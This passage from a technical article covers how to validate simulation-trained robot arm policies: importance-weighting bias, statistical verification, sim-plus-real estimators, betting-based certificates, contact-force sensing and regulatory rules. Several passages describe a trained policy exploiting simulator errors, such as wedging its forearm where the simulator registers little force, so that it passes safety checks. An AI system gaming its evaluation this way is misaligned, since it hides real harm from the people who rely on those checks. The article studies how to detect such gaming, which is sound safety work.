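where c_max is the largest cost per step and w_t is the average clipped weight at step t. If the reported averages applied at every step, the cost could be underestimated by up to 20, 8 and 1.3, against budgets of 5, 8 and 1.4.

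These worst cases occur only if all the lost weight falls on costly steps, and the early steps, which count most, probably lose less weight. Still, the proof alone doesn't establish that the approved policies were safe. The evidence for that is the researchers' separate measurements of each policy's cost.

A higher maximum weight reduces this bias but requires more data. Suppose the total cost of each reach is at most 1 and the candidate never incurs a cost. At 95% confidence, a single test with a maximum weight of 2.72 needs about 160 baseline reaches, compared with 29 direct trials. With a maximum weight of 16, it needs about 950 baseline reaches.

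The team must also keep its recordings separate from training. If it uses the current baseline's data to recalibrate the simulator, or changes its training method because a candidate failed, the next candidate needs fresh recordings. The bound also requires the real environment to stay the same, so a worn gripper or a new type of jar can invalidate it.

### Statistical verification in simulation

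In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) verify a policy in simulation before any hardware trials. They draw random starting states and disturbances, and accept the policy only if every run stays within the safety limits and meets a performance threshold. They aim for 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios would fail, which takes 459 runs without a failure.

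When a run fails, the team adds its scenario to the training set, retrains the policy and restarts verification with new scenarios. This prevents a policy from passing just because it was tuned to the old ones. But training and verification use the same simulator, so its errors affect both. If the simulator computes almost no force on a wedged forearm, wedging never counts as a failure, however many scenarios the team tests.

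Curcio and colleagues produced verified policies for a cart balancing a pole and for a four-rotor drone. On the real machines, the policies trained with added noise tracked their targets more accurately than a conventional controller, even in the wind from a powerful fan. The researchers didn't run hardware tests of the policies that had failed verification, so the comparison doesn't show whether verification predicts real-world safety.

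Another experiment suggests that passing verification may not be enough to show that a policy is safe. Two drone policies from an early stage of training had passed verification over a small range of starting states. Neither could complete a course in a second, more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The course may have taken the drones outside the verified range, but real-world use could do the same.

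Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, try to bound the prediction error for every state and action. Such a bound would still hold after optimisation, whichever states and actions the trained policy used. So far, they have only bounded the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator that they assume is close to reality. Their proof also requires motion to change smoothly with the starting state, but contact can make the motion change abruptly.

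### Combining many simulated runs with a few real ones

Badithela and colleagues use real trials to correct a simulator's average. They run the same policy in matching real and simulated scenes, then add the average difference to the result of a much larger set of simulations. Suppose 60 reaches have an average penalty of 0.12 in reality and 0.05 in simulation, a difference of 0.07. If another 2,000 simulated reaches average 0.06, the corrected estimate is 0.13.

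*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method that gives simulated results more weight when they track real ones more closely. If the correlation between paired results is ρ, even unlimited simulation can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ², or 25% for a correlation of 0.5.

| Study | Task and measure | Correlation | Reduction in real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
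| Badithela and colleagues | Picking up objects, single-task policy | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Badithela and colleagues | Picking up objects, general policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same policy, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |
| Luo and colleagues | Driving at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 0.995 | 83% |
| Luo and colleagues | Four-legged robot, error in walking speed | 0.07 | almost none |

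The walking policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, whereas the picking policies were trained on demonstrations. We might expect the walking policy's low correlation after optimisation, because training lowers the simulated error everywhere and leaves little variation to compare with reality. But this is only one policy, and the simulator may have modelled the robot badly. When Luo and colleagues used some of the real trials to learn a better prediction from the commanded speed, the variance of the estimate fell by 6%.

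Badithela and colleagues' correction remains valid for a policy trained against the simulator, provided that the real trials use the finished policy in randomly chosen scenes. But such training can make the simulations useless. If the simulator scores every reach as perfectly safe, the corrected estimate is just the average of the real trials. Using a correction measured on an earlier policy is riskier, because the new policy may have shifted towards contacts where the simulator's errors are larger.

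Rare harm is also easy to miss. If 1% of reaches cause a violation that the simulator doesn't detect, 60 real trials have a 55% chance of containing none. Badithela and colleagues' intervals stay wide because they allow for this possibility. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals based on the correlation method can be too narrow when there are few real trials. Most of the measures in the table concern performance, and Kim and colleagues caution against treating task success or general robustness as direct evidence of safety.

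For a policy that may have exploited its simulator, the strongest of these methods is the betting method in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026). It runs the policy on the real robot and uses a bank of simulators only to decide how to bet on each outcome. Simulators that predict the real outcomes well gain influence over later bets. A bad simulator leads to poor bets and a wider confidence interval, but the interval still contains the true average with the stated probability.

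In experiments, the intervals were about 52% narrower on average than those from existing methods, and about 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. The candidate policy still has to run on hardware, so testing it can cause harm.

In a test of a 1% violation rate, even the best bet can multiply the gambler's capital by at most 1/0.99 per clean trial, so reaching 20 still takes 299 clean trials. Other methods need fewer real trials because they assume a limit on how far simulation and reality can differ. As Chen and Weng point out in discussing one such method, the result is valid only if the assumed limit is correct, and a policy that exploits the simulator can exceed that limit.

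### Measuring contact force on the real arm

All methods that use real data depend on the robot recording its costs correctly, which is harder for contact force than for speed or position. A force sensor in the wrist measures the force between the arm and the gripper, so software has to subtract the forces caused by the gripper's weight and inertia to get the contact force. The sensor also can't detect a collision with the forearm.

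Torque sensors in the joints detect contact along most of the arm, but they measure only its net effect. If the jar and the divider push on the forearm from opposite sides at about the same point, most of the force cancels, as it did in the simulator's net reading. If the team used the joint reading as its real cost, Dejavu could approve the wedging policy even with unlimited data and no clipping.

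Touch-sensitive skin can measure the two forces separately if it covers both sides of the forearm, including the bolt head. The team could also build force sensors into a dummy jar, which would survive impacts that break glass. The dummy has to be as stiff as a real jar, since stiffness affects the peak force.

The sensor must also be fast. The stiff 707 N impact in the earlier example lasts 4.4 milliseconds, so a sensor that takes 100 readings per second would miss it more than half the time. At 1,000 readings per second, at least one reading would show 94% or more of the peak, unless a filter smooths the signal.

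To test a robot's contact with people, testers replace the person with a measuring device. A spring and a soft pad imitate the stiffness of a specific part of the body, while a film or an array of sensors records the pressure. ISO/PAS 5672, an international specification from 2023, describes methods for measuring these forces and pressures.

### Official rules on simulated evidence

Some regulators accept simulation as safety evidence if the developer shows it is credible for that purpose. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow virtual tests but require manufacturers to validate their simulation tools. In its 2023 guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for stronger evidence of credibility when a decision depends heavily on a model and a mistake would have serious consequences.

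A credible validation of the jar policy would have to include the contacts the trained arm makes, such as wedging its forearm against a divider.
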